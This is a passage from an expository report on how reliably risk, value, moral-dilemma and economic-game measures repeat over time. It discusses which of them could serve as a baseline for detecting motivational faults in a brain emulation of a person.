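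In the balloon task, a person inflates a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds money, but the balloon may burst, and the person then loses the money earned from that balloon. The score is usually the average number of pumps.

Researchers can also measure attitudes to risk without gambles. They can ask people to rate how willing they are to take risks, in general or in one area of life, such as driving or health. These self-ratings are stated preferences, which psychologists also call propensity measures. Researchers can also ask people to count their risky acts, such as how many cigarettes they smoke per day or how many drinks they had in the past week.

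Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, compared these approaches using 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. For each type of measure, they estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that was not random error. Retest correlations are near this share when sessions are close together and fall as the gap lengthens.

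Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested far fewer people but gave them all the same 39 measures. The participants were 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing the measures, and 109 of them repeated the measures six months later.

| Type of measure | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Six-month retest correlation (Frey and colleagues) | Average correlation between measures of this type (Bagaïni; Frey) |
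|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.41; 0.20 |
| Counts of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.21; 0.18 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.20; 0.08 |

The figure for counts covers a wide range, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Behavioural tasks also supplied only 1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations in Bagaïni and colleagues' data, and covered mostly financial decisions. Even so, both teams found that tasks were the least repeatable measures. With a reliability of 0.25, a person who has not changed could move from about the 12th percentile to the 88th between two sessions without exceeding the noise threshold.

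Measures of different types barely correlate. For example, how far someone inflates a balloon barely predicts whether they consider themselves a risk-taker. In the larger analysis, the average correlation between any two risk measures was 0.17, and correlations between types were around 0.1 or lower. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between tasks and self-ratings.

### Whether one trait underlies the measures

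Noise limits how strongly measures can correlate, but it seems to explain little of the disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of the measures accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. When Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for measurement error, the gap between tasks and self-ratings remained.

Some psychologists conclude that people construct their risk preferences during the test. On this view, a person works out what a gamble is worth from the wording, the layout and whatever comes to mind, and a swelling balloon brings different things to mind than a list of lotteries. Andreas Pedroni, one of Frey's co-authors, led a 2017 paper on the disagreement between tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that tasks agree poorly both in what people do and in the parameters that models estimate from their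 choices, so fitting a model to each task does not seem to reveal a shared preference.

The other position is that people have a general and stable attitude to risk which the tasks fail to capture. Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a single score representing what their 39 measures have in common, and called it R. It accounted for about a fifth of the variation in those measures (61% of the 31% that their model explained). Its retest correlation after six months was 0.85. R was prominent in several self-ratings and in counts of real activities such as smoking, but it explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks.

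The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because Frey and colleagues defend R as a trait but also suggest that people construct preferences in the tasks. They also found narrower factors for health, money, recreation and other areas, so someone who takes risks when climbing may be cautious with a pension.

Self-ratings might agree with each other because people hold a consistent picture of themselves, whether or not it is accurate. Against this, Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait. Reports by people who knew the participants correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. Frey and colleagues also allow that the tasks' usual payments may be too small to bring out people's real attitude to risk. If so, better-paid tasks might agree more closely with self-ratings.

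### Choosing measures for the baseline

If people construct their preferences during the test, a baseline can record only how the person responds to particular tasks, not a general attitude to risk. Researchers would then have to give the emulation the same tasks, with the same wording, layout and order, and compare the results task by task. A mismatch on the balloon task would be evidence of a difference on that task, not of greater recklessness in general.

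If there is a general trait, the best measure of it is R, a combined score from many self-ratings and counts. R has a retest correlation of 0.85, so the smallest change it can detect is about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for a typical task in the same study. But an emulation that had become bolder with money and more timid about its health might have the same R as the original.

Self-ratings have another weakness that is specific to testing emulations. Frey and colleagues suggest that self-ratings are stable because people answer by recalling episodes from their lives. An emulation with intact memories would recall the same episodes, so it might describe itself as cautious, as the original was, even if a motivational error had made it reckless. Tasks require a fresh decision, so they could expose an error that self-ratings would miss, if there were enough sessions to average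 out the noise.

A reasonable baseline would therefore include both. Kirby's questionnaire is short enough to repeat at every session, and six rounds take about half an hour. A longer adjusting task in at least some sessions would give a finer estimate of k. Adding a second reward, such as food, would help show whether a change was specific to money. For risk, the person could rate their willingness in several areas of life, with several questions for each, since Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with more than one item were considerably more reliable. Lottery choices deserve priority over the balloon task because they were the only tasks in Frey and colleagues' battery that shared a common factor, though that factor was not very stable over six months.

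An emulation's count of risky acts could be compared with the person's only after the emulation had run for some weeks with real opportunities to take risks. If asked about the past month's drinking soon after it started running, it could only report what the original person drank.

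## Measuring values by questionnaire

Self-ratings of risk-taking are more repeatable than gambling tasks, and psychologists also study broader values by having people describe themselves. The two dominant families of questionnaire are Shalom Schwartz's inventories, which cover what people consider important in life, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers what they judge to be right and wrong.

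### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz proposed in 1992 that ten basic values form a circle. In order, they are self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) and universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature). Neighbouring values serve similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who devotes their life to gaining power, for example, will often have to act against universalism.

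In *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. For instance, they separated power over people from power over resources, and concern for nature from concern for humanity. The finer division makes measurement somewhat less precise. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the revised questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

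In the usual format, people read short portraits of different people and rate how similar each one is to them. A portrait for self-direction might describe someone who likes having new ideas and doing things in an original way. In one version, the 21-item Human Values Scale documented by the German social science institute GESIS, answers run from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). Most values have two portraits, and a value's score is the average of its ratings. Researchers often reverse the scale so that a high score means the value is important.

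Some people rate nearly every portrait as like them, while others give few high ratings. Schwartz therefore recommends centring the scores by subtracting the person's average rating from each one. He argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and so on how important a value is to someone compared with their other values.

### Comparing two profiles

Suppose a woman completes a questionnaire that has two portraits for each value, once in March and again in April, and her emulation completes it later. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 6, where 6 means most important. The last column, also invented, shows a typical profile for people of her age and country.

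| Value | March | March, centred | April | April, centred | Emulation, centred | Typical, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.5 | +1.5 | 5.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Stimulation | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Hedonism | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Achievement | 4.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Power | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Security | 4.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
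| Conformity | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | +1.5 | 5.0 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Universalism | 4.5 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The woman's average rating fell from 4.0 in March to 3.5 in April, and the emulation's was 4.0. Before centring, her April scores differ from her March scores by 0.5 points on average, not much less than the 0.7 by which the emulation's scores differ from them. Centring cuts her difference to 0.2 and leaves the emulation's at 0.7. The emulation has moved away from benevolence and universalism, towards power and achievement.

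Researchers can also correlate the two profiles across the ten values. The woman's April profile has a correlation of 0.96 with her March profile, and the emulation's profile has a correlation of 0.56. But the typical profile correlates with hers at 0.83, because she, like most people, ranks benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the emulation has ordinary human values. Subtracting the typical profile from both sets of scores before correlating them gives 0.88 for the woman's retest and 0.65 for the emulation. Since a correlation ignores the size of the differences, researchers should also report the average difference. By that measure, the typical profile is 0.4 points from hers, which is closer than the emulation's profile.

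The typical profile should come from the person's own generation. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found clear differences in values between generations.

Centring would also hide an equal fall in all ten ratings, which might happen if the dopamine fault made an emulation care less about everything. Forced-choice formats cannot detect such a general loss of interest either. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* describes one, in which people pick the most and least important values from a set instead of rating each one. This avoids differences in how people use the rating scale. Researchers should keep the raw ratings and check whether the emulation's average lies outside the range of the person's baseline sessions.

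### How stable values are over the years

For *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave a portrait questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. Correlations between sessions averaged 0.69 over the first gap and 0.77 over the second. Real changes in people's values during those years would have lowered the correlations, so the questionnaire is probably at least this repeatable over a few weeks.

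For a single value measured in one session before the scan and one after, those correlations give a smallest detectable change of 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations. If centred scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, that is about one point. The emulation's 1.5-point shifts in power and benevolence would exceed this threshold, but its one-point shifts in achievement and universalism would be borderline. Checking ten values separately also makes false alarms more likely. If the noise in each were independent, an unchanged person would exceed at least one threshold about 40% of the time.

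Studies of larger and younger samples found similar results. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a national probability sample of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years. Participants' value priorities were highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) peaked at age 50 and then declined. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports medium-to-high consistency over three years among 465 students aged 15 to 18, though on average benevolence became relatively less important to them and power over people relatively more important.

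These correlations measure rank order among people, so they could stay high even if everyone's priorities had shifted in the same way. Profile stability is whether one person's priorities keep their order, such as benevolence above power. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) analysed the two separately in *Sixteen going on sixty-six*, which compared people's personality traits in adolescence and 50 years later. Testing an emulation of one person requires the profile comparison, so the published rank-order figures are only an indirect guide to how closely the emulation should match the person.

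Values do change in adulthood. Researchers have cited *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a systematic review of longitudinal studies using Schwartz's values, as evidence both that adult values rarely change and that they can. Studies have linked changes to migration, raising children, terrorist attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, and waking up as an emulation would be at least as large an upheaval.

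The circle may help in interpreting a change. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi et al., 2009) reports four longitudinal studies in which, when a value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. If an emulation's scores for power and universalism both rose sharply, that would be unusual for a human and a reason to suspect a fault. A change that fits the circle is weaker evidence that there is no fault. For example, a fault in reward processing might lower stimulation, hedonism and achievement together, and because these are neighbours on the circle, the result would look like an ordinary change in values.

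### Moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, people build their moralities on a few kinds of intuition. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures five of them with 30 items. In half of the items, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was treated differently from others, is when they decide whether something is wrong. In the other half, they rate their agreement with a moral statement, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed.

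Graham and colleagues (2011) gave the questionnaire twice, about a month apart, to 123 students with an average age of 20. Curry and colleagues (2019) did the same with 137 people with an average age of 53.

| Foundation | What it concerns | Retest correlation, Graham | Retest correlation, Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding harm to others | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | Equal or deserved treatment | 0.68 | 0.46 |
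| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and tradition | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The gap between the teams' correlations affects how small a change a baseline can reveal. With a correlation of 0.82, the smallest detectable change is 1.2 standard deviations, but with 0.46 it is 2.0, which is as poor as a typical risk task. The delays were similar, so they do not explain the gap.

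In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced a revised version, the MFQ-2, based on data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). This would help in testing an emulation, since a person who believes in rewarding effort and a person who believes in equal shares could get the same score on the old fairness scale. They also dropped the relevance items, which had confused some researchers and made the scales less consistent. They wrote 116 new statements and narrowed them down in stages, aiming for six per foundation. People now rate how well each statement describes them.

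Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, found that care scores clustered near the top of the scale and purity scores near the bottom. An emulation that matches a person's near-maximum care score would therefore match many other people's scores too, and if it had become excessively tender-hearted, it would have little room to score higher.

### The dispute over whether foundations are stable

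Smith and colleagues (2017) tested Australian twins twice, about two years apart. They reported that individuals' moral foundations varied substantially between the tests and that these changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes. If so, the questionnaire would be a poor baseline for anyone.

Defending his own theory in *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016), Haidt replied that Smith and colleagues had barely measured the foundations the first time, because they had used only two relevance items for each. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) reflects how well the items on a scale agree with each other, and its maximum is 1. In Haidt's own data from 28,596 people, the two-item scales averaged 0.53, against 0.74 for the full six-item scales. The 20-item version that Smith and colleagues used in the second round had a consistency of 0.71 in the same data. If those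 figures approximate reliability and the errors are independent, scores from the two rounds could correlate at no more than √(0.53 × 0.71), or 0.61, even if nobody had changed, which supports Haidt's objection.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith answered with new data in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019). They found political orientation more stable than foundation scores, and argued that political beliefs shape people's moral foundations more than the other way round. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) reanalysed the moral statements in their three-wave panel of 127 people. Average correlations for the five foundations ranged from 0.68 to 0.73 over two and a half years, and from 0.73 to 0.83 over the following year. Foundation scores may well be less stable than political orientation, but when measured with a proper questionnaire they are about as stable as Schwartz's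 values.

Individual answers are less steady than these correlations suggest. Depending on the foundation, 13% to 20% of answers switched between agreement and disagreement over the two and a half years, and 10% to 15% did over the following year. People who had switched on a statement once were much more likely to switch on it again, which looks more like wavering than a lasting change of mind. Three or more baseline sessions would show which statements a person wavers on, so researchers could give those less weight. Rehren found that judgments of dilemmas in which one person must die to save several were about as repeatable as answers to the questionnaire statements.

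Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that agreeing with a general statement is different from judging a particular case. Someone might always agree that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do, and still approve of a particular medical experiment on mice.

### The problem of self-description

Values inventories have the same weakness as self-ratings of risk, because an emulation with intact memories could describe itself as the original person did while making different choices. If it remembered years of donations, it might sincerely rate a portrait of a generous person "very much like me" but still keep all the money in a giving game.

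In his reply to Smith and colleagues, Haidt raises a similar worry about living people. He calls the relevance items "self-theories" about how one makes moral judgments, which may be inaccurate, and says he and his colleagues added the agreement items to get closer to actual judgments. The MFQ-2 no longer has the relevance items, but its answer scale makes every question an explicit self-description. Among 1,099 adults in Turkey, MFQ-2 scores correlated at 0.09 or less with how much people gave or contributed in two economic games. Only a few players' choices were carried out with real money, which may have weakened the correlation, but the result gives little reason to infer an emulation's generosity from its questionnaire answers.

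A mismatch between the person's questionnaire answers and the emulation's is more informative than a match. If an emulation remembers the person's life but describes itself very differently across several sessions, something has probably changed in what it values or how it sees itself. Questionnaires also record standards that people fail to meet. A behavioural test alone might not distinguish a man who values honesty but often lies from one who lies and sees nothing wrong with it. If the first man's emulation lies more than he did but still rates honesty highly, both he and the emulation can use his baseline as grounds for calling the extra lying a fault.

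Questionnaires can cover tradition, purity, loyalty and concern for nature, which no practical set of games could. The Human Values Scale and the MFQ-2 together have 57 questions. At ten seconds per question, a session takes under ten minutes, and six baseline sessions would take about an hour. The sessions should be weeks apart, because someone who remembers their earlier answers may repeat them, which would make the within-person noise look too small.

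The emulation should complete the inventories soon after it starts running and again after some months of making its own decisions. By then it will have observed its own choices, and if it has become less generous, it may begin to describe itself differently.

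## Measuring moral judgment with dilemmas

People responding to a dilemma judge a specific case instead of describing their morals, as they would on a questionnaire. If the case is unfamiliar, an emulation has to work out an answer rather than remember one.

### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but people approve of pulling the lever more readily than of pushing the man. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reports that Bago and colleagues found this difference in all 45 countries they studied.

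Both cases are sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should sacrifice one thing of value, usually a life, to prevent a greater loss. Psychologists call approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" because the sacrifice gives the best total outcome, and refusal "deontological" because it follows a rule against killing. These labels describe the answers, and a person may give either answer for other reasons.

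### How often people reverse their judgments

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer et al., 2017) compared the answers of 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. They said yes or no to the sacrifice in five dilemmas, and their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two further studies, 130 and 327 people each made 32 judgments across eight contexts that tend to change how readily people accept a sacrifice. People who accepted sacrifices more readily than others in one context tended to do so in the rest, and their combined decisions were almost perfectly consistent.

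A total can be stable even when the individual answers change. To examine this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, one person's death would save several others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise. In the table, a reversal is a rating that crossed the midpoint of the scale.

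| Proposed act | Retest correlation | Ratings that moved | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a surgical patient to give five others his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Cut a fellow hostage's throat so the rest can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
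| Smother a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| All six | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so they were not just small movements around the midpoint. Of the 288 participants, 54% reversed at least one judgment, 21% reversed two or more, and about 5% reversed three or more.

The organ case had the fewest reversals but one of the lower correlations, probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient and so their answers differ little. The overall correlation of 0.66 is the same as in Helzer and colleagues' study, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged the correlations for single dilemmas, while Helzer and colleagues correlated averages of five yes-or-no answers.

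### Whether people had changed their minds

If people reverse a judgment because they have thought about it and found a better answer, the new answer should last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing back 241 of the participants for a third session, 6 to 8 days after the second. The correlation between the second and third sessions was somewhat higher, at 0.74, but 12% of judgments still reversed. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again.

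In an earlier analysis of the same data, Rehren found that when a rating moved one way between two sessions, it tended to move back between the next two. The slope relating the second change to the first was −0.39. Random variation around a fixed opinion would give a slope of −0.5, and lasting changes of mind would give a slope of zero. In a simple model that combines the two, random variation accounts for nearly four fifths of the variance in the changes.

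The participants' own accounts also suggest that few of the reversals were reasoned changes of mind. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about willingness to revise beliefs were no more likely to reverse. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misjudge the causes of their own decisions, so participants may not have reported some reasoned changes.

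### What to expect from a perfect copy

A perfect emulation that took the six dilemmas a week after the person's baseline session would more likely than not reverse at least one judgment. A single reversal, even a dramatic one, is therefore almost no evidence of a fault. If the emulation approved of pushing the man off the bridge and the person had refused, the person might also have approved on another day.

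The number of reversals is more informative. Three or more reversals out of six would be unusual, since only about one living person in 20 did that. But an emulation with a fault that made it reverse 40% of its judgments would reverse three or more only 46% of the time. With 20 dilemmas, an unchanged person would reverse six or more about 5% of the time, and an emulation with the same fault would do so 87% of the time. These calculations assume that each answer varies independently and that the person reverses at the average rate.

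Ordinary wavering reverses answers in both directions, while a fault that weakened an emulation's aversion to harming people would push its answers towards approving the sacrifice. An average score across the dilemmas would show this shift. By the Spearman–Brown formula, using four times as many dilemmas would raise Helzer and colleagues' correlation of 0.66 to about 0.89, and reduce the smallest detectable change from 1.6 standard deviations to 0.9.

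### Repeated choices about kidneys

Two or three sessions give only a rough idea of how much one person wavers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight.

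Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible figure is 50%. Average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% for the three pairs on which more than 99% of all choices agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the three that divided people. Only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time on all six pairs.

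A stability of 86% still means that two answers picked at random from the same person would disagree about a fifth of the time on the divisive pairs, after allowing for how much the participants differed. Answers to the gas dilemma, the least stable of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's six, reversed at about the same rate.

People changed their answers mainly when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each detail, then calculated a priority score for every patient. On the divisive pairs, people were more stable when their own scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). They did not seem to be answering carelessly, because they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice.

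Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each session's choices and used it to predict that person's answer to every possible pair. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The true gap is probably wider, because the models of different people used all their sessions, which made them less noisy. Even for an artificial chooser that followed fixed rules, the models agreed on only 89% of pairs, so some of the disagreement came from fitting models to limited data. Still, an 80% match between an emulation's model and the original's would be weak evidence that the emulation had this person's priorities. Researchers should also report how well a stranger's model matches the original's.

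### Process dissociation

The usual dilemmas also don't show why someone approves of a sacrifice, and more sessions cannot fix this. The person may care a lot about the five people or care little about harming the one. Gawronski and Ng give the example of people with high levels of psychopathy, who approve of sacrifices more often than others do, probably because causing harm troubles them less rather than because they are more devoted to the general good. An emulation that had lost some of the original's concern for others might likewise seem more utilitarian.

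Process dissociation separates the two tendencies by using pairs of dilemmas. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a battery of ten dilemmas with two versions each. In one version of the crying-baby case, smothering the baby saves the townspeople from being murdered, so concern for outcomes favours the act and the rule against killing forbids it. In the other version, it only saves them from hard labour, so both considerations count against it. Researchers calculate a utilitarian score (U) and a deontological score (D) from how often the person rejects the harm:

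U = rejections when both count against it − rejections when they conflict

D = rejections when they conflict ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects the harm in six of the ten conflicting versions and nine of the ten others. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3, and her D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If her emulation rejects the harm in six of each, its U is 0 and its D is 0.6. The two have the same total on the conflicting versions, which are the ordinary dilemmas. The other versions are needed to detect that the size of the benefit no longer affects the emulation's answers.

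In three experiments with 449 people, *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* found that utilitarian (U) and deontological (D) scores correlated only weakly. Scoring the two separately also revealed effects that did not appear in the usual single score.

The method's retest reliability is unknown. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of measures of life-and-death moral decisions by Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023), covered two studies of process dissociation, neither of which tested people twice. The reversal rate in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study allows a rough estimate. If 14% of answers reverse between sessions, a U score based on ten pairs would have to change by about 0.33 to exceed the noise. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reports an average U of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.28.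 The woman's drop from 0.3 to 0 would therefore be large compared with the differences between people, but still just short of the threshold.

### The CNI model

Process dissociation does not separate respect for rules from a general reluctance to act. In most dilemmas the sacrifice requires acting, so a person who dislikes intervening will look like a person who objects to killing. The CNI model separately scores sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

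Each dilemma has four versions. In an example from Gawronski and Ng, a hospital director is treating a foreign student who has caught a contagious virus and has a weak immune system.

| Proposed act | What the virus does to others | Better outcome | Moral norm | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give her a drug that stops the spread but will kill her | Kills children and old people | Act | Don't act | C + G |
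| The same | Causes stomach cramps | Don't act | Don't act | G |
| Break quarantine to send her home for life-saving treatment | Causes stomach cramps | Act | Act | C + (1 − C)N + G |
| The same | Kills children and old people | Don't act | Act | (1 − C)N + G |

In the model, a person's answer follows the better outcome with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If neither outcomes nor norms settle the answer, the person declines to act with probability I and otherwise acts. The overall probability of reaching that last case is G = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The first row minus the second gives C, and the fourth minus the second then gives N. In practice, researchers choose the three values that best fit all the answers. Gawronski and Ng stress that the scores describe patterns in the answers and don't identify the mental steps behind them.

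They report a retest of 195 American online workers a month apart:

| Score | Retest correlation | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| C (consequences) | 0.81 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| N (norms) | 0.84 | 1.1 standard deviations |
| I (inaction) | 0.41 | 2.1 standard deviations |

C and N are therefore among the more repeatable baseline measures, comparable to the general factor of risk preference. The low figure for I is unfortunate because an emulation with the dopamine fault might well become more reluctant to act while keeping its principles.

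*Consequences, norms, and inaction* criticises the model because participants may interpret a dilemma differently from the researchers, so an apparent difference in sensitivity to norms may be a difference in how people understood the story. The usual check on the dilemmas requires only that most people read them as intended, and the rest could still affect the results. The paper also doubts how well the design measures a general bias towards inaction. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* notes that the abduction scenario, one of the original six, showed no effect of norms in any of eight studies.

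Unusual readings are less of a problem when researchers compare a person with their own emulation, because a faithful copy should misread the story in the same way. But if the emulation's N score were lower than the person's, researchers would struggle to tell whether it cared less about norms or had misunderstood who would die. After each dilemma, they could ask the person and the emulation what they think would happen if the director acted. Different answers would suggest a cognitive error rather than a motivational one.

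### Keeping the question the same

How a question is asked can reverse a person's moral ranking of two acts. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people in total. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing to be worse when they saw both together. They also favoured the direct killing more often in a matching task, which asks people to make two options equivalent, than when they chose between the acts or rated them.

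Landy and colleagues take this as evidence that people construct some moral judgments on the spot, as some psychologists believe they do with preferences about risk. If the person rated acts one at a time and the emulation saw them side by side, the emulation could appear to have reversed its principles even if it were a perfect copy.

Smaller changes of wording also matter. Gawronski and Ng combined studies that compared two questions, whether an act is acceptable and "would you do it?" The second question made people less sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act. Saying that an act's results "might" rather than "will" happen made people less sensitive to consequences. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, participants who had to think about their reasons scored about half a standard deviation higher on N than those who had to rely on intuition.

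The emulation should get the same instructions, wording, response scale and grouping of cases as the person did. If researchers change names or shuffle positions to make the cases harder to recognise, they should make the same kinds of change between the person's baseline sessions, so that the estimate of within-person noise includes any effect of the changes.

### Choosing the cases

A good battery includes cases that the person finds easy. On Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, people went against their usual choice about 1% of the time, compared with about 14% on the divisive pairs. An emulation that answered at random because of a fault would go against the original's usual choice half the time. An unexpected answer to an easy pair would be about 50 times as likely from the faulty emulation as from a perfect one, but an unexpected answer to a divisive pair would be less than four times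 as likely.

To identify one individual, researchers also need cases on which this person is firm but other people disagree. For example, someone might say in every session that it is right to push the man off the bridge. Researchers could present a large pool of cases in each of three or more sessions and select those on which the person's answer never changes. Asking how strongly the person sees each issue as a moral one may help them choose topics for the pool. In five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that people's attitudes were more stable when people saw those attitudes as more morally based, though the effect seemed to vary by topic.

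Hard cases are better at revealing small faults. Suppose a fault weakens all of a person's preferences between patients by the same amount, enough to reduce their stability on a hard pair from 86% to 69%. In a logistic model like the one Boerstler and colleagues used for their priority scores, stability on an easy pair would fall only from 99% to 97%. The fault would be almost impossible to see in the easy pairs, but it could show up in the total for several dozen hard ones. Kidney choices suit this purpose because they are quick. People took an average of 8.5 seconds on each of the repeated pairs, so a session of 60 would take less than ten minutes.

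A few questions about reasons would also be useful. The Defining Issues Test asks people to rate and rank 12 considerations after each of six dilemmas, and Ni and colleagues report retest correlations of 0.71 to 0.81 for it. If the emulation reversed a firm judgment, researchers could then see whether it also rated different considerations as important.

Sacrificial dilemmas mostly concern harming one person to help others, so they reveal little about what someone would give up for strangers. The nine-item Oxford Utilitarianism Scale covers both, and Ni and colleagues consider it psychometrically sound. One part measures whether people think harming someone is permissible for a greater good. The other measures whether they endorse helping people impartially when it requires personal sacrifice, such as giving away most of their income. The second part records only what people say about such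 sacrifices, so a baseline also needs tasks in which they have money to give away.

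## Measuring fairness, generosity and trust with economic games

Someone may endorse giving away most of their income and still keep all of a $20 windfall. Economic games record what people do when a choice costs them money, so they could reveal whether an emulation that describes itself as generous acts that way. But studies have reached different conclusions about how closely living people's choices match when they repeat a game.

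### Four games and their rules

| Game | Rules | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum with another, who has no say. | Generosity |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a split. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. | The responder's willingness to pay to refuse an unfair split |
| Trust | A sender passes some money to a receiver. The researcher triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. | The sender's trust and the receiver's trustworthiness |
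| Public goods | Each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot. The researcher multiplies the pot and divides it equally. | Cooperation |

*Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences* (Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok, 2012) uses a public goods game in which four players each get 20 tokens to keep or put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and gains the group 0.6 overall. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets 44.

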